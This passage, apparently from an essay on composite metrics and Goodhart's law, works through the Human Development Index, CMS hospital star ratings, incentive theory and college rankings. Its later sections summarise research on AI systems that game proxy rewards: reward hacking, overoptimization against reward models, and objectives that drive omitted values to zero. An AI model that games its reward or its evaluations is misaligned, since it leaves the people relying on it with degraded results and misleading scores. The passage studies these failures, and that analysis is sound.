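All five designs are on the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another improves one component only by worsening the other. But only the two extremes can have the highest combined score. If w is the weight on range, the extremes score 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the balanced design scores 4 at every w. The designs (7, 2) and (2, 7) also score below one of the extremes at every weight. As the company raises the weight on range past 0.5, the highest-scoring design changes directly from the lightest to the one with the longest range.

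All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum means sliding that line outward until it touches the last available option. If the front bulges outward, changing the line's slope selects different compromises. If the front has a dent (a non-convex part), as it does here, the last option the line touches is always to one side of the dent and never at the bottom of it.

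Whether the company has lost anything depends on what it wanted. If it rents out bicycles and cares only about the average of its fleet, it can buy half its bicycles at each extreme and average 5 on both components, which beats (4, 4). But a commuter needs one tolerable bicycle, so for a company that serves commuters, maximizing the weighted sum produces a useless one. Aggregation alone causes this failure, since both measurements are exact and nobody has gamed them.

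### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) changed its aggregation rule in 2010. Until then, the Human Development Index was the arithmetic mean of normalized scores for health, education and income. Since then it has been their geometric mean:

HDI = (I_health · I_education · I_income)^(1/3)

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), two UNDP officials, explain in *Measuring Wellbeing* that under the old formula the priority of a dimension did not depend on how badly a country was doing in it. They thought some compensation between dimensions was reasonable, but that schooling, for example, is of little use to someone who is starving. They also valued the geometric mean because multiplying all the scores on one dimension by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas in a sum it changes that dimension's relative weight. However,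 the new formula is sensitive to the minimum of each scale, because a country at the minimum on any dimension gets zero overall. In 2010 the minimums were 20 years for life expectancy and $163 a year for income per person.

The formula implies a price for a year of life expectancy, which is the extra income that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The income score uses logarithms, so for a country with income y and life expectancy L, the ratio of slopes works out as

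price = y · ln(y / 163) / (L − 20)

In the 2010 Human Development Index, which uses a geometric mean, the extra income needed to offset the loss of one year of life expectancy falls towards zero as a country's income per person approaches the lower bound of $163. With an arithmetic mean and the same bounds, it would be about 10% of income in every country.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much annual income per person the index treated as equal to an extra year of life expectancy. The value was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. Zimbabwe's score would have risen under a policy that added 52 cents to annual income per person and shortened lives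 by a year. Ravallion found that the index's switch to the geometric mean caused this disparity, though different bounds for scaling the components would have reduced it. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UN office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that any rule with imperfect substitution gives more weight to whatever a country has least of, which in Zimbabwe was income. He also denied that the ratios are valuations of life. He said the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, and income adds a great deal to these in a poor country and almost nothing in a rich one.

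In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that UNDP had dropped the old formula because of its trade-offs, so it could hardly call the new formula's trade-offs irrelevant. He agreed that perfect substitution was a flaw, but said that an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty would have removed it without such odd trade-offs. Rodríguez had already objected that this alternative also abandons the special treatment of income, and that Ravallion had given no ethical reason for doing so.

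Marc Fleurbaey, in *On Human Development Indicators* (2018), defends the lower value of a year in poor countries on different grounds. He argues that anyone would rather live an extra year with Italy's income and education than with Zimbabwe's, so the year adds more to a measure of how well Italians live. Saving lives in Zimbabwe can still be more urgent because people there are worse off, but that is a judgment about priorities between countries, which the index does not make. This is a good answer to the complaint that the index treats poor people's lives as worth less. It does not justify the figure of 52 cents, which is a trade-off between Zimbabweans' own income and their own years of life.

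That figure depends heavily on Zimbabwe's income being just above the minimum. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keep the geometric mean but set the minimum income at $100. Their worked example is Benin, with an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years. The implied price of an extra year of life expectancy there is about $340, or 9% of income, close to what an arithmetic mean would give. Fleurbaey recommends either justifying each minimum strongly or checking that the conclusions hold under other choices.

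The 2010 switch hardly affected the order of countries, since the rankings under the two formulas had a correlation of 0.999. But it changed how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another, which would matter to a government that used the index to choose between a road and a clinic. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) similarly found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produce less sensible rankings.

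## Hospital and nursing-home star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US government's health insurance for older people, gives about 70% of American hospitals a rating of one to five stars. CMS intends the ratings for patients and their families, who would otherwise have to compare dozens of separate statistics on its Care Compare website. It launched the ratings in 2016 and has revised the method four times. Two of the revisions changed how the method combines its measures, because hospitals had received ratings that were hard to defend.

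### How 52 measures become a star

CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a presentation to hospitals, describes the current method in nine steps. CMS starts with the measures on its website that at least 100 hospitals report, which came to 52 in 2026. It standardizes each one and reverses the scale where a lower figure is better. It then sorts the measures into five groups and takes the simple average within each group. The summary score is a weighted sum of the group scores:

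M = 0.22·(mortality + safety + readmission + patient experience) + 0.12·(timely and effective care)

If a hospital has no score in a group, CMS scales up the weights of the others in proportion.

| Group | Weight | Weight without a safety score | Hospitals reporting at least one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 28.2% | 4,133 |
| Safety of care | 22% | – | 3,372 |
| Readmission | 22% | 28.2% | 4,308 |
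| Patient experience | 22% | 28.2% | 3,496 |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | 15.4% | 4,549 |

Scaling up the remaining weights has the same effect as assuming that the hospital's safety score equals its average on everything else. This overrates a hospital with good survey results and an unmeasured infection problem, and underrates a careful hospital that does badly on the other measures.

The weight of a single measure isn't fixed either, because it depends on how many other measures share its group. The safety group has eight measures. Each counts for 2.75% of the summary score at a hospital that reports all eight, but 7.3% at a hospital that reports only three. Adding measures to a group also changes their weights. In 2025 the patient experience group had eight measures, so nurses' communication with patients counted for 2.75% of the total. In 2026 CMS added five measures from a survey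 of outpatients and split two existing measures in half, which brought the group to fifteen. The weight of nurses' communication fell to about 1.5%, although CMS had not decided that it mattered less.

To receive a star rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three of the five measure groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. CMS compares it with a peer group of hospitals that have enough measures in the same number of groups. Of the 3,203 hospitals rated in 2026, 71% had enough measures in all five groups, 23% in four and 6% in three. The peer groups are a rough substitute for comparing similar hospitals. Half of the hospitals with enough measures in all five groups are teaching hospitals, compared with 9% of those with enough in four.

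Within each peer group, CMS uses k-means clustering to turn the summary scores into stars. The algorithm sorts the scores into five clusters so that each score is as close as possible to its cluster's average. The cut-off between two neighboring clusters lies halfway between their averages. The highest cluster receives five stars and the lowest receives one. CMS then makes a final adjustment for safety, which it introduced in 2026.

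### How a hospital can change stars without changing its care

Of the 2,853 hospitals with stars in both 2025 and 2026, 53% kept the same rating, 29% went up and 18% went down, according to CMS. Most of those whose rating changed moved by one star, but 139 moved by two or more. Two hospitals fell from five stars to two, and two rose from one star to four.

Some of these hospitals presumably improved or deteriorated, but the method can also change the rating of a hospital whose own performance stays the same. For example, if the three-star cluster averages 0.10 and the four-star cluster averages 0.40, the cut-off between them is 0.25, and a hospital with a score of 0.27 gets four stars. If the other hospitals in the four-star cluster improve and raise its average to 0.50, the cut-off rises to 0.30, and the hospital drops to three stars. CMS tells hospitals that this can happen. In *Overall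 Hospital Quality Star Ratings on Care Compare*, CMS's collection of questions about the method it adopted in 2021, one hospital asks why it fell from four stars to three although its percentages were the same.

A change of peer group can have the same result. In 2026 CMS added a measure of deaths across the whole hospital to the mortality group. This gave 404 hospitals the third mortality measure they needed to complete the group. Of these, 89 qualified for stars, 257 moved from the three-group to the four-group category, and 58 moved from the four-group to the five-group category. The hospitals that moved were then graded against different competitors. Two hospitals in the same city may both have four stars even though the clustering algorithm graded them on different curves. Patients can't see this because CMS doesn't publish the peer groups, on the grounds that they would confuse people.

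For the same reasons, the stars are a poor guide to whether hospitals in general are improving. The share with four or five stars rose from 37% in 2025 to 42% in 2026, and TechTarget, a technology news publisher, described the new ratings as an overall improvement. But the share could have risen that much without any improvement in care, because CMS standardizes the scores against the hospitals in the data and sets new cut-offs every year, and in 2026 it also changed the measures and added 350 hospitals that had no stars the year before.

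An earlier revision, in December 2017, had a much larger effect. After CMS updated its statistical method, about 10% of hospitals received five stars, compared with about 2% under the previous method, according to Open Minds' *Under New CMS Hospital Care Rating Methodology, More Hospitals Earn Highest & Lowest Ratings*. The changes included computing an integral more accurately and no longer trimming extremely good and bad summary scores before sorting them into clusters.

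### When the data set the weights

Until 2020, CMS estimated each group score with a latent variable model instead of averaging the group's measures. The model treated the measures as imperfect signs of a single quality that nobody can observe directly. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' presentation *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021), the old method had 51 measures in seven groups. Four groups had weights of 22% each, as they do today, and three smaller ones had 4% each. These group weights were a policy decision, but the model determined the weights of the measures within each group.

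In its simplest form, the model for one group is

x_hk = γ_k·α_h + ε_hk

where x_hk is the standardized score of hospital h on measure k, α_h is the hospital's unobserved quality, and ε_hk is whatever else affects that measure. The loading γ_k is the correlation between measure k and the unobserved quality. The model estimates the loadings from the correlations among the measures, and then estimates each hospital's quality by giving measure k a weight proportional to

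γ_k / (1 − γ_k²)

This expression grows very quickly as the loading approaches 1. If one of eight safety measures has a loading of 0.9 and the other seven have loadings of 0.2, the first has a relative weight of 4.74 and each of the others 0.21. The first measure therefore makes up 76% of the group score and the others about 3% each. With a group weight of 22%, that one measure determines about 17% of the hospital's summary score, more than the three smaller groups combined.

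This method had a reasonable basis. If eight measures really do reflect one underlying quality, the one most closely related to the rest is the best guide to it and deserves the most weight. An algebra test, for example, is a better guide to mathematical ability than a test that depends mostly on handwriting. The method also spared CMS from having to defend weights that a committee had made up.

But hospital safety may not be a single quality. The group now contains six measures of infections, one of complications after surgery, and PSI-90, a composite of ten kinds of complication, such as pressure sores and falls. A hospital can be good at preventing infections from catheters and bad at preventing falls. If the measures are barely correlated, there is no common quality for the model to estimate, and its estimate may mostly reflect one measure instead. If the measures are completely uncorrelated,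 the model fits the data equally well whichever measure is used as "quality", with a loading anywhere up to 1 on that measure and zero on the rest.

Very small correlations can decide the weights. Suppose that in a group of eight measures, measure A has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the other seven, which are uncorrelated with one another. The best fit gives A a loading close to 1, so the group score is almost entirely A. If measure B is the one correlated with the others in the next year's data, the group score becomes almost entirely B. The group score of a hospital that does well on A and badly on B will then fall sharply, even if none of its eight scores has changed.

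The best-known case is Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, which learned from a preview of the July 2018 ratings that it would drop from five stars to three. Rush's analysts traced the drop to the group of safety measures. PSI-90 had dominated the group in earlier ratings, but with the new data the model shifted most of the weight to complications after hip and knee replacements, which affect only a small part of a large hospital's patients. CMS did not publish the July 2018 stars. It explained in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period* that some hospitals' ratings had changed during the confidential preview, and that it wanted to analyze the method further before publishing.

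This failure could have happened even if nobody had gamed the rating and every safety measure had been accurate. It was harder to spot than a badly chosen nominal weight because the measures inside the group had no nominal weights to compare with the result. The group's 22% was public and stable, but the influence of each measure inside it could change from one release to the next. This made the target nearly useless for a hospital trying to improve its rating, since a manager who spent two years reducing the complications in PSI-90 might find that they no longer counted.

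Bad data caused a separate problem with the same group, which a simple average would not have prevented. At the end of May 2017, CMS canceled that July's update because of errors in PSI-90 and two infection measures (American Hospital Association, 2017).

In 2021 CMS replaced the latent variable model with simple averages, merged the three small groups into one with a weight of 12%, and introduced the peer groups. Equal weights are not obviously right either, because PSI-90 covers ten kinds of complication but has the same weight as a measure of one kind of infection. But a hospital can now work out in advance what an improvement on any measure is worth, and correlations in other hospitals' data no longer alter the weights. The measures in each group still change. The whole rating used 46 measures in July 2023, according to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating* (2023), and uses 52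 now.

### Five stars with poor safety

Averaging fixed the weights but still let a high score in one area make up for a low score in any other, so in principle quiet rooms and polite staff can offset infections. Some hospitals did receive five stars with safety scores in the lowest quarter, which CMS decided was unacceptable.

CMS's fact sheet *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS) and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) describes a two-stage remedy. In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can receive at most four stars. From 2027, CMS will instead deduct one star from every such hospital, down to a minimum of one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

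| Stars from the clustering step | Final stars in 2026, if safety is in the lowest quarter | Final stars from 2027, if safety is in the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cap lowered the rating of 15 hospitals in 2026. Since 385 hospitals received five stars, only about 4% of those that would otherwise have had five were in the lowest quarter for safety. If safety had been unrelated to the rest of the score, the figure would have been closer to 25%. The weighted sum was therefore already keeping most hospitals with poor safety out of the top category, and the cap removed the few exceptions.

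The deduction will affect far more hospitals than the cap. Using 2024 data, CMS estimated that the cap would lower the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction those of 459, or 16%, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A hospital subject to the cap cannot reach five stars through better scores in other areas. Hospitals below five stars can offset the deduction that way. For example, one that would have had three stars can return to three by improving its mortality or survey scores enough to reach the four-star cluster. Safety still has a nominal weight of 22%, but it now affects the rating twice, through the weighted sum and through the deduction.

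When a participant in the presentation asked whether the emphasis on safety would diminish the other groups, CMS replied that a hospital with very poor safety could still reach four stars. A patient therefore can't rule out poor safety by choosing a four-star hospital. CMS does not plan to mark capped hospitals on the website, but a hospital can tell whether its rating was capped by comparing its summary score with the published range for five stars.

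Because the rule applies to the lowest quarter of the hospitals compared, a quarter of them will always be subject to it, even if all of them become much safer. CMS acknowledges that a hospital could receive a lower rating even though its overall performance had improved. It defends the threshold by arguing that hospitals should "do no harm" and that no safety measure is close to the point where nearly all hospitals do well. This answers the objection for now, but the rule has no fixed standard that every hospital could meet to avoid the deduction.

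The threshold also concentrates the reward for improvement on hospitals just below it. From 2027, a hospital just below the 25th percentile can gain a whole star from a slight improvement in safety, as long as its summary score stays in the same cluster. A hospital at the 5th percentile would gain only what the weighted sum gives it, unless it improved enough to pass a fifth of its competitors. If the aim is to protect patients, the hospitals at the very bottom most need a reason to change. Waiting-time thresholds similarly encourage a focus on the cases closest to the line.

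Hospitals with fewer than three safety measures are exempt. Based on the figures for each peer group, this applies to 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals, or 26%. CMS has a good reason for the exemption, since one or two measures are not reliable enough to justify taking away a star. It also says that hospitals generally can't choose which measures to report, which makes the rule harder to avoid. However, a small hospital with too few measures to assess its safety well may now get more stars than a large hospital with safety known to be mediocre.

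### Nursing homes and English hospital trusts

CMS also rates nursing homes from one to five stars, but it combines the components by a sequence of rules instead of a weighted sum. It starts with the home's star rating from state inspections. It adds a star if the home has five stars for staffing and subtracts one if the home has only one, then does the same with the home's rating on a set of quality measures. A home with one star for inspections can gain at most one star from the other two components combined.

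A home with three stars from its inspectors can reach five overall through staffing and quality measures. Homes supplied their own staffing figures for the first decade after the rating began in 2008, and they still fill in the patient assessments from which CMS calculates many of the quality measures. The two components that could raise a mediocre home to five stars were therefore the ones it could most easily influence through its own reporting. In 2018 CMS began to take staffing from payroll records, which it can audit. This made the staffing component more reliable but did not change how the rating combines its components.

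A rise in self-reported stars while inspection stars stay flat is weaker evidence of inflated figures than it seems. CMS awards inspection stars by ranking homes within each state, with five stars for the best 10% and one star for the worst 20%, so the distribution would hardly change even if every home improved. Staffing and quality stars depend on thresholds that stay fixed for long periods, so more homes can pass them over time by improving either their care or their paperwork. Comparing reported staffing with payroll records is a more direct test, because both measure staffing.

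England introduced a different kind of cap in September 2025, when it began publishing league tables of its National Health Service trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. The tables combine measures such as waiting times, safety and finances into an average score, which places each trust in a segment from 1, the best, to 4. Under the 2025–26 framework, a trust with a financial deficit could not be placed higher than segment 3, however good its care. This may be a sensible priority for officials who oversee public spending, but a patient who sees a trust in segment 3 can't tell from the segment alone whether the problem is its care or its finances.

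## How optimization moves effort to the cheapest component

Mortality and patient experience each make up 22% of an American hospital's summary score, but keeping wards quiet at night may be much cheaper than preventing deaths. Anyone trying to raise a score on a limited budget has to consider what each component costs to improve as well as its weight. If those costs are constant and the composite is a weighted sum, the score rises most when the whole budget goes to a single component, which may be the one with the smallest weight.

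### Weight divided by cost

Suppose a manager scores a software team on the number of security flaws it fixes, x₁, and the number of pages of documentation it writes, x₂, and gives partial credit for unfinished work:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A flaw takes c₁ hours to fix and a page takes c₂ hours to write. If the team spends all of its B hours fixing x₁ flaws and writing x₂ pages, then c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ = B. An hour spent on component k produces 1/c_k units of it and adds w_k / c_k to the score, however many hours the team has spent. If this rate is higher for pages than for flaws, moving any hour from flaws to pages raises the score, so the team gets the highest score by spending all its time on pages. With more than two components, the team likewise gets the highest score by spending all its time on the one with the largest w_k / c_k.

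Suppose a team has 10 hours, and its score gives a weight of 0.8 to each flaw fixed and 0.2 to each page written. Fixing a flaw takes 10 hours and writing a page takes 1 hour, so an hour adds 0.08 to the score if spent on flaws and 0.2 if spent on pages. The team can score 0.8 by fixing one flaw or 2.0 by writing ten pages. To maximize its score, it fixes no flaws, although a flaw has four times the weight of a page.

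Raising the weight on flaws doesn't change how the team divides its time until the weight passes 10/11, or about 0.91, where it is ten times the weight on pages. The team spends all its time on pages at 0.90 and all of it on flaws at 0.92. At exactly 10/11 every division of the time gets the same score, so no choice of weights makes the team prefer a mixture.

If four pages are worth as much as one fixed flaw, the team made the right decision. The ten pages are a failure only if the manager meant the 0.8 to express importance rather than how many pages equal one fixed flaw, or if the first page is much more useful than the tenth.

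### What produces a mixture

The table shows what the team would do under several changes to the example. The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 in every row except the last, which has no weights.

| Rule | Flaws fixed | Pages written | Hours spent on flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, each page slower than the last | 0.475 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Weighted sum, credit for at most 3 pages | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
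| Weighted geometric mean | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.1 |

In the second row, the team writes the easy pages first. The time needed per page starts at 1 hour and rises steadily by half an hour with each page written. After three pages, which take 5.25 hours, it is 2.5 hours per page. An hour of writing then adds 0.2 / 2.5 = 0.08 to the score, the same as an hour spent on flaws, so the team switches. In general, when each further unit takes more effort, an optimizer works until w_k divided by the marginal effort is equal for every component it works on. A component that takes too much effort from the start still gets none. With only five hours, for example, this team would never get to the flaws.

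A cap on credit for pages works similarly, but the manager has to know how many pages are enough. The team always writes pages up to the cap first, because they still take the least effort per point. A cap of ten pages or more would change nothing.

The geometric mean, M = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂, gives a particularly simple result. Maximizing M is the same as maximizing w₁·ln x₁ + w₂·ln x₂, and an extra hour on component k adds w_k / (c_k·x_k) to that sum. At the best plan this rate is equal for both components, so the spending on each, c_k·x_k, must be proportional to its weight. Since the weights add up to 1,

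c_k·x_k = w_k·B

With the geometric mean, the team spends 80% of its time on flaws and 20% on pages, however long each flaw or page takes. The weights then set how effort is divided, as many people assume they do, but only if the team starts from zero. A team that has already fixed three flaws and written no pages would spend 2 of its next 10 hours on flaws and 8 on pages, because the formula counts the existing fixes as 30 hours already spent. If the weighted sum did represent the manager's goal, switching to the geometric mean would lower that sum from 2.0 to 1.04.

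### When weak incentives are best

Economists reached a similar result when they asked why so many employees receive a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) for several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁ to t_n, at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy measurements of the results and pays a wage that rises by α_i for each measured unit of task i. The worker increases effort on each task until its marginal cost equals α_i.

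Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills, t₁, but nobody can measure how well the teacher develops higher-order thinking, t₂. If B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each, the best rate of pay for test results is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here r is the teacher's aversion to risk, σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error in the test, and C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on basic skills raises the marginal cost of effort on thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the corresponding amounts within each task. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking, so the numerator subtracts the value of that lost effort. If the loss is large enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even though basic skills are valuable and even if the test is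 perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, the school should pay a larger bonus.

When effort can move freely between tasks, the teacher will work on both only if α₁ = α₂. This is the weight-to-cost rule with equal costs. The school can't pay for thinking skills, so α₂ is zero, and α₁ must also be zero for the teacher to work on both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed then shifts all of the contractor's attention from care to speed, so a fixed wage is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. This is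 plausible for contractors and teachers, but it doesn't hold for a training algorithm, which optimizes only the reward.

The theory fits some of what firms do. In research that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of independent agents, when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees have a reason to look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. These patterns do not rule out other explanations.

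An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives, so that the two kinds of task don't compete for the same person's time. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) analyzes a related arrangement, in which a designer gives copies of one language model different objectives and combines their outputs. The paper proves that this can sometimes produce results that no single objective could get from one copy, including outputs that mix more characteristics.

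### Which kinds of effort a score can encourage

So far each activity has raised a single component. In practice, one activity often raises several, which gives designers a good reason to combine measures. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. The student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which improves both scores. Suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone.

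If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two components count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If scores rise in proportion to effort and each weight is between one third and two thirds, the student spends all the available time studying. This is what the teacher wants, even though studying is not the fastest way to raise either component.

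This fails if dishonesty raises scores too quickly. Suppose studying is worth only 1 point an hour on each component. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and have 20 minutes left over. No grading formula that rewards higher scores can make this student study, because the grade depends only on the scores. The teacher would have to change the measurements, for example by supervising the test.

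Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such formula can make a given division of effort optimal, a weighted sum can too. Their theorem allows ties, so it doesn't contradict the software example, in which the geometric mean produced a mixture and no weighted sum did. With weights of 10/11 and 1/11, every division of the team's hours scores equally well, so the manager can't count on getting 8 hours on flaws and 2 on pages. Where effort has diminishing returns, a weighted sum can often single out one mixture, but the designer needs to know the returns to choose the weights, and the model assumes that the designer does.

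### Missing components and wrong exchange rates

The teacher's thinking skills and the contractor's care had no weight, whereas the security flaws had a weight of 0.8. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the case of missing components. A person cares about a set of attributes that compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, since the robot could otherwise take resources from it. It also gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily worse off than at the start. Roughly, extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very far.

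"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This value peaks at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimization raises these two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If a platform started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, its total would rise from 18.8 at first and then fall to 14.1. The early rise makes the problem hard to notice.

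If the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement four times the weight of the other two, the first two rise to 6.9 each and the others settle at 1.7 each, for a total of 17.1. This is worse than 20 but much better than leaving the other two out, because the more revenue the system already has, the more each further unit takes away from the other attributes. When each unit takes away the same amount, a component with the wrong weight can end up at zero as if it were missing, as happened to the security flaws. The remedies still differ, because a manager can correct wrong weights with measurements that are already available but has to find a new measurement for a missing component.

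Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put both cases into one model of AI training. They write r_i for the reward's weight on quality i and w_i for its true importance, and assume that the AI system behaves as if it were maximizing a mixture of the two:

v_i = λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives the system's behavior. For a quality that the reward omits, r_i is zero. The ratio v_i / w_i is therefore lowest for the omitted qualities, but it is also below 1 for any quality that the reward includes with too small a weight. Wang and Huang suggest computing these ratios before releasing a system, to predict which qualities it will neglect.

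The suggestion is useful, but the paper goes too far in predicting that a quality gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true importance. When the total effort is fixed, the result also depends on the other weights. Suppose three qualities each deserve a third of the weight, but the reward gives them 37%, 63% and nothing. If quality rises with the square root of effort and the reward drives behavior almost completely, the first quality's share of the effort falls from 33% to about 25%, even though it is overweighted, because the second is overweighted more and draws effort away from it. The paper is a theoretical preprint and does not test its predictions on real systems.

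### The case for adding more metrics

Adding metrics is still a standard remedy for Goodhart failures, and the statistical argument for it is good. Suppose K proxies all measure the same goal, with M_k = G + ε_k, and their errors are independent with variance σ². Averaging the proxies partly cancels the errors and reduces the error variance to σ²/K. In the earlier model of regressional Goodhart, where the errors varied as much as the goal, a score 10 points above average on one proxy implied an expected advantage of only 5 points on the goal. For the same score on the mean of four proxies, the expected advantage is 8 points, and for the mean of nine it is 9.

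This is a strong argument for averaging several examiners' marks for the same essay, which are noisy measurements of one quantity. It applies less well to a composite of different things, such as security and documentation, where measuring both more precisely would not change the team's plan. Manheim includes diversification among his strategies for better metrics. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggest that combining proxies may be key to reducing Goodhart effects, but leave this to future work.

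The benefit shrinks if the proxies share errors. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average is

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

which never falls below ρσ², however many proxies there are. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of proxies would raise the expected advantage in the example only from 5 points to 6.7.

Experiments with reward models show both the benefit and this limit. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested groups of reward models. They scored each answer by either the lowest score in the group or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Using these scores to pick the best of many sampled answers almost eliminated the decline in quality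 that heavy optimization against a single reward model causes. In reinforcement learning, the groups reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found a less complete improvement in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the models' training differed from the first stage rather than only in the last. But some forms of reward hacking survived because all the models in a group made similar mistakes. Both experiments used models that are now old, but reward models of any size can inherit the same biases if they learn from the same human judgments.

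Averaging also helps less when extreme errors are common, since strict selection then favors options that the proxy has badly misjudged. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how strict selection can safely be when the error is independent of the goal. With normally distributed errors there is little danger, because the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers declines extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. The limit is much tighter when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible. In that case, with an overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

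Averaging does not remove a power-law tail. If the chance that an error exceeds x falls as x^(−a), then for large x the chance that the average of K independent errors exceeds x is about K^(1−a) times the chance that a single error does. With a = 3 and ten proxies, extreme errors become 100 times rarer, but their chance still falls as x^(−a), so a strict enough search will find them. The median of the proxies would be safer, because one huge error can't move it far.

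Errors with thinner tails can sometimes do more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and constructed an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail. But when goals and errors are normally distributed, they found that the goal keeps rising under optimization even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

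All these calculations assume that errors are accidental, but an optimizer can look for the proxy that is easiest to inflate. Suppose a score has one component, which takes 10 hours to inflate by a point. The designer adds nine others and averages all ten, which cuts the variance of independent errors by 90%. If one of the new components takes only half an hour per point to inflate, an optimizer can raise it by ten points in 5 hours. This raises the average by one point in half the time it took to raise the original score by the same amount.

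## University rankings

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American colleges since 1983, so the colleges have had four decades to learn which parts of its composite score are easiest to raise. The 2027 edition, published in September 2026, covers more than 1,700 institutions. It classes 422 of them as national universities, which offer many undergraduate subjects as well as master's and doctoral degrees, according to Times Leader's *Wilkes University, King's College among local schools ranked by U.S. News*.

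### The formula and its weights

The score is a weighted sum of up to 17 standardized measures. *Pepperdine Improves Four Spots in 2027 College Rankings*, a report in the student newspaper Pepperdine Graphic, gives the main weights for national universities. The last row of the table is the weight left over after the other rows.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Survey of presidents, provosts and deans | 20% |
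| Graduation rate | 16% |
| Graduation rate compared with the rate U.S. News predicts | 10% |
| Graduation rate of students with Pell Grants (federal aid for low-income students) | 5.5% |
| The same, compared with other students or institutions | 5.5% |
| Students who return for a second year | 5% |
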